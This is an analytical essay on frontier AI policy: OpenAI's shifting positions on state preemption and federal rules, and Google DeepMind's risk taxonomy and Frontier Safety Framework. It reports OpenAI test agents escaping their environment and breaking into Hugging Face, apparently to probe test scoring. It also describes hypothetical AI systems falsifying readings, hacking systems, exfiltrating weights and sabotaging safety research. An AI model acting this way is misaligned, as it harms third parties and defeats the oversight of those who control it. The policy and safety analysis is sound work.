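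Altman's own forecast makes the change harder to explain. In 2023 he had said that licensing was meant for AI as it approached AGI. In his 2025 statement he was confident that AGI would arrive during Trump's presidency, which ends in January 2029, so by his earlier reasoning the time for a licence was much closer. However, he had also loosened the definition, calling AGI a "weakly defined term" for a system that works at human level in many fields. The AGI he now expected may therefore have been less powerful than the one he had wanted to license.

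Altman accepted some regulation. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, he said no, but added that he had become more afraid of policy going too far as he "learned more about how the world works". He agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on risk, and told Senator John Hickenlooper that outside testers had found problems OpenAI missed. Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether the country needed its standards institute, NIST, to set technical standards. The executives from Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave said yes, while Altman thought it could be helpful but was not necessary.

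Senator Cynthia Lummis then brought up state laws. Altman said it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules and asked for a single federal framework with a "light touch". None of the other witnesses disagreed.

### The ten-year moratorium

Cruz had opened the hearing by praising the moratorium on internet taxes that Congress enacted in 1998, which he credited with protecting online commerce from the states. Later that month the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a similar moratorium for AI, which would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models and systems. The Senate version tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband.

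Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a shorter ban with Cruz, then abandoned the deal and moved to strike the provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July. Opposition to the ban was weaker than the margin suggests, because Cruz and other supporters also voted to drop it once the compromise had failed. Still, the vote shows that nearly every senator preferred keeping the existing state laws to passing a contested ban in a budget bill.

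Frontier developers differed on preemption. In its submission for the Action Plan, Google had urged the government to preempt what it called a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules on frontier AI, TechTarget reported. Just Security found that preemption was a recurring theme across the submissions it compared. Anthropic, however, publicly opposed the moratorium. Musk campaigned against the whole budget bill because of its effect on the national debt, so his campaign is little evidence of xAI's view of state AI laws.

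The moratorium would have provided the relief from state laws that OpenAI had asked for in March, but not the single federal framework it had asked for in May.

The White House kept pursuing preemption after the vote. In the AI Action Plan, published on 23 July, it told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding certain federal funds. In December, after supporters had failed to put preemption into the annual defence bill, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he also threatened some states' broadband funding and told officials to draft a proposal for Congress. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so these measures relied on lawsuits and financial pressure. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote that actual preemption would require Congress to act. The FRONTIER Act is a later attempt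 to pass preemption through Congress.

### The letter to Governor Newsom

Six weeks after the Senate vote, OpenAI turned to California, where the legislature was considering SB 53, the successor to SB 1047. In a letter of 11 August titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked Newsom to treat a developer as meeting California's requirements if it had signed the EU code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. He also wanted exemptions for small developers, which could not absorb compliance costs as easily as large ones.

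Lawyers call such an arrangement a safe harbour because it protects a company from one set of rules if it meets another. This can be sensible, since the EU code covers much of the same ground as SB 53 and is stricter in places. A company that already writes a full safety plan for the EU gains little by writing a second one for California.

But the wording was generous to developers. Lehane wanted California to exempt companies that signed the code, without requiring them to follow it. The European AI Office could not enforce the underlying duties until August 2026, so for the first year California would have deferred to rules that no one could yet enforce. An agreement with CAISI was an even weaker substitute, because it was voluntary and concerned tests of capabilities that matter for national security. Neither route would have required companies to report incidents to California's authorities.

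In the letter, Lehane did not mention SB 53 by name or explicitly ask for its defeat. In the critical essay *The Safe Harbor Trap*, nomadsvagabonds argues that the proposal was aimed directly at the bill's core mechanisms. That seems right in substance, since SB 53 was the main California bill that such an exemption would have affected. Alex Goryachev (2026) goes further and writes that OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed. The letter supports the narrower conclusion that OpenAI tried to make the law optional for companies in its position.

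In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) described the choice as between clear national standards and a patchwork drawn from about 1,000 state bills. It asked readers to imagine the Space Race if state-by-state rules had held back work on transistors. The analogy only weakly supports the case against SB 53, which regulates safety plans and incident reports but lets developers choose what research to do.

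Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) explains that the law reflects the findings of a report he had requested after vetoing SB 1047. The final text gave OpenAI a small part of what it wanted by letting the state accept a federal standard for incident reporting in place of its own, provided the federal one is at least roughly as strict. OpenAI welcomed the law as a path towards harmonising state and federal rules.

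### Fifty regimes or none

OpenAI's best argument is that a developer releasing one model nationwide could have to satisfy fifty different state laws, and that dangerous capabilities are a matter of national security, where the federal government has expertise that states lack. Lehane told Newsom that states cannot carry out tests that require secret information, such as tests of whether a model gives real help with a weapon. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) also treats preemption as a question of national security and economic power as well as federalism.

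The second point is strong on testing, and it is a good reason to fund CAISI and give it early access to models. It does not justify California giving up published safety plans or whistleblower protections, since neither requires secret information and a developer can work with CAISI while obeying SB 53.

The first point was reasonable in 2025, when nobody knew how many of the bills would pass. But by December 2026, only three states had major frontier safety laws, and these were similar enough that a company could handle most differences by following the strictest version everywhere.

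The main objection to OpenAI's position is that in 2025 there was no federal law to replace state laws. If Congress had overridden state rules on frontier models that summer, the remaining constraints on developers would largely have been their own promises. OpenAI's answers to Schatz's written questions show how uncertain these can be. He asked whether OpenAI still maintained the voluntary commitments it had made to the Biden administration. According to the Senate Commerce Committee record, OpenAI answered that it "continues to prioritize" safe, secure and transparent AI, which neither confirms nor withdraws the commitments. OpenAI did say it remained committed to a separate set of pledges made at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

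Altman also asked for a federal framework in May, but the only one OpenAI had described in any detail was the voluntary partnership, which companies could stay out of if they disliked the terms.

### Fit, cost and timing

OpenAI's proposals differ in how much they address the fear of a Chinese lead in AI. More electricity and data centres would help American developers train stronger models, and export controls would hold back Chinese developers. Relief from state safety laws would do much less. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish a safety plan, which OpenAI was already doing, and its fines are tiny compared with the $500 billion planned for Stargate. A law that required prior approval or imposed heavy liability could slow a developer down, but Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, the bill that came closest to that.

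Preempting state AI laws without replacing them fits poorly with the dangers raised in 2023, because it would have removed rules on loss of control and weapons without adding any mandatory safeguards.

Almost everything OpenAI requested in its March submission would have saved it money or brought it customers. That does not make the China scenario insincere, since a company that believed in it would naturally want American firms, including itself, to grow quickly. But the submission is poor evidence of conviction, because a company with no fear of China would have had reason to request most of the same things. OpenAI's signing of the EU code is better evidence, since the code is stricter than SB 53 in several respects. Signing was still a limited sacrifice, because the AI Act bound OpenAI whether it signed or not.

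**Timing.** One change by March 2025 was the release in January of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that came close to the best American systems. OpenAI cited it as proof that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. R1 was a reason to worry more about China, but Altman did not seem very worried by it. When Cruz asked him in May how big a deal DeepSeek was, Altman answered, "Not a huge deal." He told the committee that the American lead was not large. He said it would be bad if DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT and other American apps, but he saw no sign of that.

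The government had also changed. OpenAI opened its submission with a quotation from Trump's executive order, and Lehane praised the administration as "incredibly accessible" in an interview for Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*. thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* attributed Altman's reversal to his representing his business and fitting in with the mood. The documents mostly support this reading. OpenAI already preferred federal to state rules before the election, so politics does not explain that preference. But OpenAI went from wanting a compulsory federal licence to wanting a voluntary partnership with the federal government, while its own framework still listed most of the dangers the licence was supposed to prevent.

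## OpenAI's return to mandatory regulation in 2026

In June 2026, fifteen months after proposing a voluntary partnership with the federal government, OpenAI published a policy agenda and a longer blueprint that asked Congress for binding rules. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) repeated the request more urgently on 9 September. In between, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Most of OpenAI's change of position came before the break-in, even though the break-in looks like the obvious reason for it.

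### The June blueprint

OpenAI set out the details in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a nine-page blueprint dated 2 June. The next day it summarised the blueprint in an agenda that also covers schools, jobs, deepfakes and data centres (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI proposes that states first settle on similar laws and Congress then write their common content into a national law, a sequence it calls "reverse federalism." The templates are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The national law would require large developers to evaluate severe risks, publish safety plans, secure unreleased weights, protect whistleblowers and hire an outside auditor every year. It would override state laws on the same risks, while states would keep control of matters such as child protection and electricity.

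OpenAI still wanted federal law to preempt state laws, as it had in 2025, but now it named the duties that would replace them. It also moved away from its earlier request for liability protection, writing that the law should not give companies "blanket safe harbors", though that wording leaves room for narrower ones.

Congress would also make CAISI permanent, fund it and give it access to classified computing facilities. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would examine each model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend improvements, but it could not block the release. The developer would publish the findings and explain what it had done about them.

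*OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among OpenAI's requests. The word "gates" overstates the requirement, because a model cannot fail the evaluation. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty, so Congress could make the requirement ineffective by underfunding the agency. The licence Altman proposed in 2023 was much stricter, because the regulator could have refused or revoked it.

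Some of the plan would also help OpenAI commercially. Federal agencies would stop using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. OpenAI already had a testing agreement with CAISI, so the rule would mainly exclude competitors without one, including foreign developers.

### AI research done by AI

OpenAI's argument now rests on two scenarios. In the first, AI systems speed up the research that produces the next AI systems. OpenAI expected this to increase competition between developers and between countries, while governments had little idea how fast it was happening. Eventually people might be unable to understand or steer the technology. OpenAI thought this could be the most consequential frontier safety issue of the coming decade. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thezvi welcomed the passage on self-improvement but thought it played down the scope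 of the problem.

OpenAI acknowledged that governments might not learn enough about this from evaluations before public release, and proposed a second kind of review. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine a developer's progress towards self-improvement, its most capable internal deployments and its monitoring of them, and report to CAISI. This fits the scenario well as a way to find out what is happening, but it does not give anyone the power to act on a bad report, since the blueprint leaves policymakers to decide on any further safeguards later.

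OpenAI's use of the term "recursive self-improvement" also shifted over the summer. In June it saw "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in existing systems, and explained the term as AI accelerating AI development. In September Lehane wrote that AI agents could do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days, but that this was not recursive self-improvement. He added that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening and that nobody should pursue it until it could be done safely. The narrower meaning is defensible, but a law that used it might not apply until AI systems were already doing most of a company's research. The threshold would depend largely on the measurements that OpenAI wants CAISI to develop.

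### The break-in at Hugging Face

The second scenario, an AI agent getting past security controls, had already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI was running an internal test that prompted models to look for advanced ways to exploit security weaknesses. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. According to METR's investigation, published on 26 August, about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack after exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked.

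OpenAI had told the agents to attack something, but not Hugging Face. Their attack on Hugging Face fits the September post's definition of misalignment, in which a model pursues an objective in ways that violate human intent or established boundaries, whether or not it is conscious or malicious. The attack is strong evidence that agents can escape a developer's controls, but weaker evidence for the more extreme scenario in which a model tries to stay out of human control permanently, because these agents seem to have wanted a better test result.

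The June blueprint would have done little about the incident. OpenAI had proposed incident reports only for deployed models, and at least one of the models involved was unreleased. CAISI's evaluation would have come later, before a public release. Only the periodic review of internal monitoring could have revealed the weakness in advance.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran made a similar mistake in the AI Kill Switch Act, which they introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown of a dangerous system, but it would probably not have applied to the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing.

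### What OpenAI added in September

The proposal in the September post would partly close this gap. Lehane proposed requiring companies to promptly notify the victim in writing if their model bypasses another organisation's security controls without permission and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. The duty would apply during development and evaluation, so it would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Lehane said OpenAI had already argued for this requirement in California.

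The notice would go to the victim, not to the government or the public. Lehane also supported reporting other serious incidents to the federal government, but OpenAI was still working out which ones. A company cannot send a notice until it knows what its models have done. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. A duty to notify would therefore have told Hugging Face only who the attacker was. For this reason, Lehane also wanted a legal duty to monitor models for misaligned behaviour, which is probably more useful than a duty to notify.

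| Subject | June blueprint and agenda | September post |
|---|---|---|
| Federal testing | Mandatory evaluation by CAISI, without power to block a release | Common testing requirements, with the blueprint as the plan |
| Incidents | Reports on deployed models | Also notice to victims of break-ins during development or evaluation |
| Monitoring inside the company | Periodic review by outside assessors | Also a duty on developers to monitor and to show that safeguards work |
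| Slowing development | A decision for democratic governments, not for one company | Shared standards for when to slow or stop |
| State laws | Support for three, then preemption | Support for four more bills, with no mention of preemption |

Lehane's post does not mention preemption, but OpenAI may still have supported it, since he still presented the blueprint as the path to a federal law. He wrote that states should keep raising their standards until Congress acts. The post also does not mention China, the main subject of OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House.

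The four bills were all from California and had already passed the legislature, so only Governor Newsom's decision remained. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. Three of the bills mainly put duties on others:

- SB 813 covers the independent organisations that assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 regulates AI auditors.
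- AB 1864 makes companies that synthesise DNA, and makers of the equipment, follow federal screening standards.

The DNA bill directly addresses concerns about biological misuse, because it could stop an attacker at a physical step even after a model has given them advice. The fourth bill, SB 1119, protects children who use companion chatbots. It could impose significant costs on OpenAI but has little to do with frontier risks.

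Lehane also wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, but the 2025 record doesn't show support when it could have affected the outcome. OpenAI was then asking Newsom for an exemption, and it welcomed the law only after he signed it. The claim is more accurate for Illinois's SB 315, which OpenAI backed in its June agenda about a month before the governor signed it.

### Congress and OpenAI since September

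Lehane wanted Congress to act before it adjourned, but that was unlikely. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a lack of consensus and a president still opposed to regulation. A day later, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) judged the window for action before the November midterm elections "essentially shut".

Lehane told lawmakers at a roundtable that OpenAI supported the independent assessments in the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. CBS News calls this OpenAI's first support for a federal mandate of this kind. The blueprint had already proposed mandatory outside reviews, but the bill sets a stricter test of whether precautions are adequate. The requirement applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at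 least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, according to amuseonx's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. OpenAI could therefore hardly be supporting it to keep out small competitors.

OpenAI did not endorse the whole bill, which sets penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) and also contains the emergency power to suspend a model. OpenAI's blueprint had given the government no comparable power. Lehane came closer to the idea on 4 November, the day after the midterms, when his essay on the 2028 presidential election called for ways to restrict or shut down potentially dangerous systems (Jolyen, *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*). Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, questioned this support for stronger standards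 given OpenAI's opposition to earlier proposals.

OpenAI's lobbying on chip export controls took longer to match its public position. The company called for stronger controls in the June blueprint, but Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China* cites an October Politico report that it had grown quieter in its lobbying for strict limits. In November, Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that OpenAI had privately told lawmakers it supported tighter controls.

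The elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The firm still considered the scope and timing of any new law uncertain, because a Republican president would have to sign it.

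Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and, according to Lau and colleagues, might go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. She had not released the full text by late November. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee, and Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes. Keith reported on 2 December that there was still no comprehensive federal law.

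Congress moved faster on construction approvals. On 1 December the House passed a bill, already passed by the Senate, to speed up approvals for data centres and other projects on federal land, according to KUNC's *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk* (2026). Trump had indicated that he would sign it. OpenAI had asked for faster approvals of this kind in 2025.

### Evidence, pressure or the share listing

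OpenAI's June blueprint already included compulsory evaluations, audits and the concern about self-improvement, so the Hugging Face break-in cannot be why the company returned to mandatory rules. The break-in is the reason for the duty to notify victims, and probably for the stronger emphasis on monitoring.

Other evidence of risk had appeared before June. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a shift in the American debate to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. OpenAI also saw AI speeding up AI development. These are plausible reasons for a company to change its mind about voluntary rules, and they match the reasons OpenAI gave.

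The case for political pressure as the explanation is at least as strong. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the blueprint appeared the day after a White House executive order on AI security, the same week Altman met congressional leaders. At about the same time, Obernolte and Trahan published their Great American AI Act, the draft that became the FRONTIER Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists independent verification and a three-year limit on state laws among its provisions. Once Congress was drafting a bill, OpenAI had more to gain from shaping it than from asking for no binding rules. The draft also offered preemption in return for duties that overlapped heavily with those in state law. Bullock considered it the best federal framework so far but thought it harmful on balance because it displaced so much state law.

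Bullock writes that the change was most visible among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI. If Mythos alarmed both the government and OpenAI, it is hard to tell whether the company was responding to the model, to pressure from officials, or to both.

Political spending by OpenAI's leadership is evidence against a complete change of heart. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, which opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay" AI development and was spending in at least 48 congressional races. Charlie Blaettler, who works for a rival group, accused industry leaders of voicing support for regulation without meaning it. OpenAI said the donation was personal, and The New York Times reported that the couple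 had backed out of giving another $25 million. Leading the Future says it also wants a national framework, which fits the blueprint's preemption but less clearly its mandatory duties.

OpenAI's approaching share listing is the weakest of the three explanations. Reuters reports that the company was preparing a public offering that could be among the largest ever, and that federal requirements could hurt profits if they delayed new models. Investors might welcome a single predictable rule and a company that looks responsible after a serious incident, but not delays. The blueprint meets both preferences, because CAISI would work to a deadline and could not block a release. But those terms would suit OpenAI just as well if it stayed private, so the listing adds little to its ordinary commercial interest. Trahan's rewrite is a harder test of OpenAI's position than anything the company endorsed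 in 2026, because a federal floor would deny it the preemption it has sought since 2025.

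## Google DeepMind's four categories of risk

In April 2025, Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which sorts the risks of AGI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The paper proposes technical measures against misuse and misalignment, and leaves the other two out of its plan.

The paper is a research agenda and does not call for any particular law. But it explains how harm could occur in more detail than OpenAI's 2023 post on superintelligence, so readers can work out which laws would fit Google DeepMind's analysis.

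"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" covers only "severe harm", meaning incidents that would significantly harm humanity. Human extinction clearly qualifies, while a fatal self-driving car crash does not, because human drivers cause fatal crashes all the time. The paper leaves it to society to draw the line between the two. For lesser harms, it recommends that companies release a technology in stages, watch what goes wrong and fix it. With severe harm, the first incident may be a disaster, so developers have to take precautions before the evidence is clear, and some of these will turn out to be useless or counterproductive.

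### Who intends the harm, and what the system knows

Shah and colleagues group together harms that similar measures could prevent, whereas many lists of AI dangers name outcomes, such as cyberattacks or pandemics. The grouping depends mainly on who intends the harm and whether the AI system knows that it is acting against its developer's wishes.

Damage to a power grid could belong to any of the four categories. Google DeepMind's paper uses the grid to illustrate a mistake, and the other three examples in the table were invented here for comparison.

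| Category | How the grid fails | Who intends the harm | What the AI system knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A hacker tells an AI system to break into the grid's control software and cut the power | The hacker, against the developer's wishes | Does not affect the category |
| Misalignment | An AI system running the grid overloads a line to meet its performance target and sends the operators false readings | The AI system, in the sense that it acts knowingly | That its developer would not want this |
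| Mistake | An AI system overloads a line that needs maintenance and burns it out | Nobody | It is unaware that the line needs maintenance |
| Structural risk | Competing electricity companies use AI systems to cut costs, each reduces its reserves to match its rivals, and a cold spell causes a blackout | Nobody | Each system may do its own job well, but none is responsible for the total reserve |

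The damage may look the same in all four versions, but the remedies differ. Blocking the hacker's account would not stop a control system from falsifying its readings. Better maintenance records would prevent the mistake but would not help if the system already knew about the danger. In the structural version, a company that alone kept a larger reserve would lose customers to cheaper rivals, and the blackout would probably happen anyway. Google DeepMind defines structural risk as harm that could not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls.

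Google DeepMind uses "know" very broadly. A model can knowingly cause harm even if it acts on an instinctive bias, or if its training has convinced it that a harmful action is good. It does not have to hide anything. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, the company's blog post on the paper, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI system that, when asked to book cinema tickets, hacks into the ticketing system to get seats that other people have already taken.

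### Cases that are hard to classify

Google DeepMind acknowledges that its categories do not cover every risk and that some risks fall into more than one. For example, a misaligned model might recruit a criminal to help it copy its weights out of the company, which would involve both misalignment and misuse.

Google DeepMind divides loss of control among three of its four categories. It is misuse if a person deliberately helps an AI system escape control, misalignment if the system escapes against its developer's intent, and a structural risk if people gradually hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back. California's SB 53 and similar laws, which use thresholds of casualties and damage, do little about gradual loss of control.

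Under Google DeepMind's definition, the break-in at Hugging Face was misalignment only if the agents knew that OpenAI did not intend it. Otherwise it was a mistake. OpenAI's definition of misalignment covers the break-in whatever the agents knew. Google has had less serious problems of this kind with its own agents. It analysed one million internal coding tasks and found that most of the flagged issues came from overzealous agents rather than malicious ones, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees*. An overzealous agent may or may not know that it has gone too far, so its behaviour could fall into either category. Incident reporting laws should therefore cover both misalignment and mistakes, or a company could avoid reporting an incident by calling its model's behaviour a mistake.

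The taxonomy also has no category for a developer that deliberately uses its own model to do harm, for instance to seize political power. Misuse, misalignment and mistakes are all defined by what the developer did not intend, and such harm isn't a structural risk either, because a change in that developer's behaviour would prevent it. Shah and colleagues warn that AI could concentrate power among the people who control it, but they discuss this under misuse, where the main remedy is the developer's own safeguards. Those cannot protect the public from the developer, so independent evaluation and protection for whistleblowers would be more useful.

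### The assumptions behind the plan

The plan is for AI systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. It leaves new risks from superintelligence to later research. The authors make five assumptions about how AI will develop:

- Developers will keep using current methods, which rely on more computing power, more data and better algorithms.
- AI capabilities will not stop at the human level.
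- Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible. Google's responsibility report of February 2026 still cited this date, according to PC Gamer's *'There is no finish line in responsible AI'*.
- AI systems may automate AI research, with each generation helping to build a better one at increasing speed.
- Capabilities will not make large sudden jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually.

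The last assumption, that progress is continuous, justifies much of what the plan leaves out. If it holds, researchers should see a new danger coming and can wait for better evidence before they design a remedy.

However, Shah and colleagues do not assume that progress will be gradual in calendar time. If AI systems speed up research, many small steps could follow within a few months. They would respond by using AI to speed up safety research as well, but they admit that they cannot predict whether automation will help safety research as much as it helps capabilities. As of October 2026, Google had found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, though AI was automating some parts of the work, according to the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on its new frontier model.

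The plan against misuse also depends on the assumption that dangerous capabilities will appear first in frontier models from a few large developers. If people could assemble the same capabilities from easily copied parts, safeguards on any one model would achieve little.

### The plan for misuse and misalignment

To prevent misuse, Google DeepMind wants to deny bad actors access to dangerous capabilities. A developer first tests whether a model could help someone do severe harm. If so, it trains the model to refuse, monitors how customers use it, limits risky functions to vetted users and protects the weights from theft. Testers then try to get past these safeguards. The developer has two defences against misalignment. First, it trains the model to pursue the intended goals, and uses other AI systems to help people judge work that is too complex for them to check alone. Second, in case the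 training fails, it limits the model's access and monitors it closely, as it would with an employee who may be disloyal.

Shah and colleagues consider Anthropic's approach, as Anthropic described it in 2023, the most similar to their own, but say they put much more weight on monitoring, security and training a model to behave well in unfamiliar situations. They contrast their plan with one that OpenAI published in 2022, which focused on getting AI systems to do the safety research. They agree with automating this research where it is feasible, but see it as a way to speed up the work rather than the main goal. They also note that a misaligned model could sabotage the research it carries out, which is one reason for caution.

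### Why the plan leaves out mistakes and structural risks

Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with mistakes, because a system that errs unknowingly is not trying to defeat the tests. They recommend making the system more capable, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, checking its actions automatically before they take effect, and introducing it in stages. They point out that such practices already make severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though partly because the paper's threshold for severe harm is so high.

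This is a reasonable way to set priorities for research, but it does not remove the need for rules. Power companies and airlines follow strict safety practices partly because the law requires them to. The comparison with human error also weakens if many grids use the same AI model, because copies of one model could make the same mistake on the same day, which rarely happens with human engineers.

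The paper leaves out structural risks for a different reason. Addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot create alone, and each risk may need its own solution. For example, if one careless company pushes ahead in a race between developers, restraint by the others may not accomplish much. Technical research can still help, since regulators can set more precise standards for AI behaviour if developers know how to train models to meet them. But the paper calls governance "equally if not more important" than the technical measures it proposes.

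Structural risk, which the plan leaves out, is the category that most needs public policy, because by definition it can remain even when one company behaves well. A developer can reduce misuse and misalignment of its own models without waiting for a law, and has commercial reasons to do so.

Misuse needs policy too, because an attacker who cannot get help from a well-protected model can switch to another company's model. Legislators can require every company to adopt the safeguards that careful companies already use, but they have far fewer tested measures to copy for structural risks.

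### The policy each category calls for

To limit **misuse**, every frontier developer should meet a minimum standard for safeguards, with independent evaluation before release. The standard should include security, because anyone who obtains a model's weights can often remove its safeguards with a little further training. Shah and colleagues also fear that AI will weaken society's existing defences by giving one person weapons expertise, helping criminals avoid detection and replacing the accomplices they would otherwise need. Governments can strengthen defences outside the AI industry, for example by helping hospitals and power companies fix software flaws quickly.

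**Misalignment** calls for rules that apply before a developer uses a model internally. The paper recommends that developers write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe. The simplest safety case shows that a model could not cause severe harm even if it tried. The paper says this argument may soon stop working for new models, and developers would then have to show that their monitoring would catch a misbehaving model in time. A law could require such a safety case and have an independent body check it. The FRONTIER Act's assessments of a company's precautions come closer to this than Illinois's audits.

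For **mistakes**, rules on particular uses work better than rules on models. An electricity regulator could require tests and backup systems before an AI system takes control of a power line. IBM's Christina Montgomery recommended a similar approach to the Senate in 2023. However, electricity regulators are not responsible for a model that escapes from a laboratory.

**Structural risks** call for rules that cover a whole market or several countries. In the grid example, a regulator could set a minimum reserve for all companies and test how their AI systems behave together. A race between developers would require common safeguards or limits, such as the cap on yearly growth in capability that OpenAI suggested in 2023. If the danger is a gradual loss of control, legislators might have to reserve certain decisions for people.

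Dragan and colleagues call a coordinated international approach to governance critical but do not describe one. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, later proposed a standards body that would evaluate individual models for cyber, biological and agentic risks, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. Its tests would therefore not cover most structural risks.

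### What the Frontier Safety Framework covers

Google carries out much of the plan through its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a set of rules for testing and protecting its models. Version 3.1 appeared on 17 April 2026 and was still the newest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). The framework has two kinds of threshold. Critical capability levels mark the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm. The new tracked capability levels are lower and are meant to catch harm that is significant but not severe.

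| Category | Thresholds in version 3.1 | When Google must approve the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; help with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Before external release |
| Misalignment | Ability to get around basic oversight (tracked); acceleration or automation of AI research (critical) | Before external release and high-risk internal use |
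| Mistakes | None | No separate process; Google's general safety practices apply |
| Structural risks | None of their own, but Google expects the AI research thresholds to heighten them | Only as part of the review for AI research |

The framework covers misuse most fully. For misalignment, Google tracks whether a model has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control." Google does not require a safety case when a model reaches this level, because it is a tracked level and not a critical one. The critical levels in this domain concern a model's ability to speed up or take over AI research. A model that is good at deception but poor at AI research might therefore not receive the strictest review.

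Google's rules for internal use partly address METR's objection that tests before release come too late. Once a model has reached one of the thresholds for misalignment or AI research, Google must approve high-risk internal uses in advance. But Google does not have to complete a full assessment until the first external release, so employees could be using a model before Google establishes that it has crossed a threshold.

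In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a personal review of the new version, a staff member of the research organisation GovAI welcomes the tracked levels and the stronger security, but finds the stealth threshold vague and cannot tell which tests would show that a model has reached it. The reviewer also criticises the limited role of outside experts and a governance section that does not say who can block a release. Without that information, outsiders cannot judge whether the people who assess the risks can overrule those who want to launch a product.

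The safety report on Gemini 4 Argon shows the framework in use, with long chapters on misuse and loss of control. In a review titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi writes that Google could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds. Thezvi also complains that many of the scores were hard to interpret and that Google chose its comparisons with older models selectively.

One of Google's rules could contribute to a structural risk. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider whether a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, because Google's release would then add little danger. Each such decision can be sensible on its own, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them, and no single company is at fault. OpenAI's 2025 framework contained a similar provision.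 A legal minimum that applied to every developer would limit how far standards could fall.

### Google's willingness to pay for safety

When the paper appeared, one commenter praised the plan but thought that safety at Google DeepMind and Anthropic depended more on whether their leaders would accept moderately costly measures.

The framework gives this criticism some support. Google acknowledges that well-resourced states might want to steal a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, but it recommends security designed to stop insiders and non-state attackers, partly because stronger protection would slow innovation. For a model that could fully automate AI research, it recommends much stronger security but stresses that the whole industry must adopt it.

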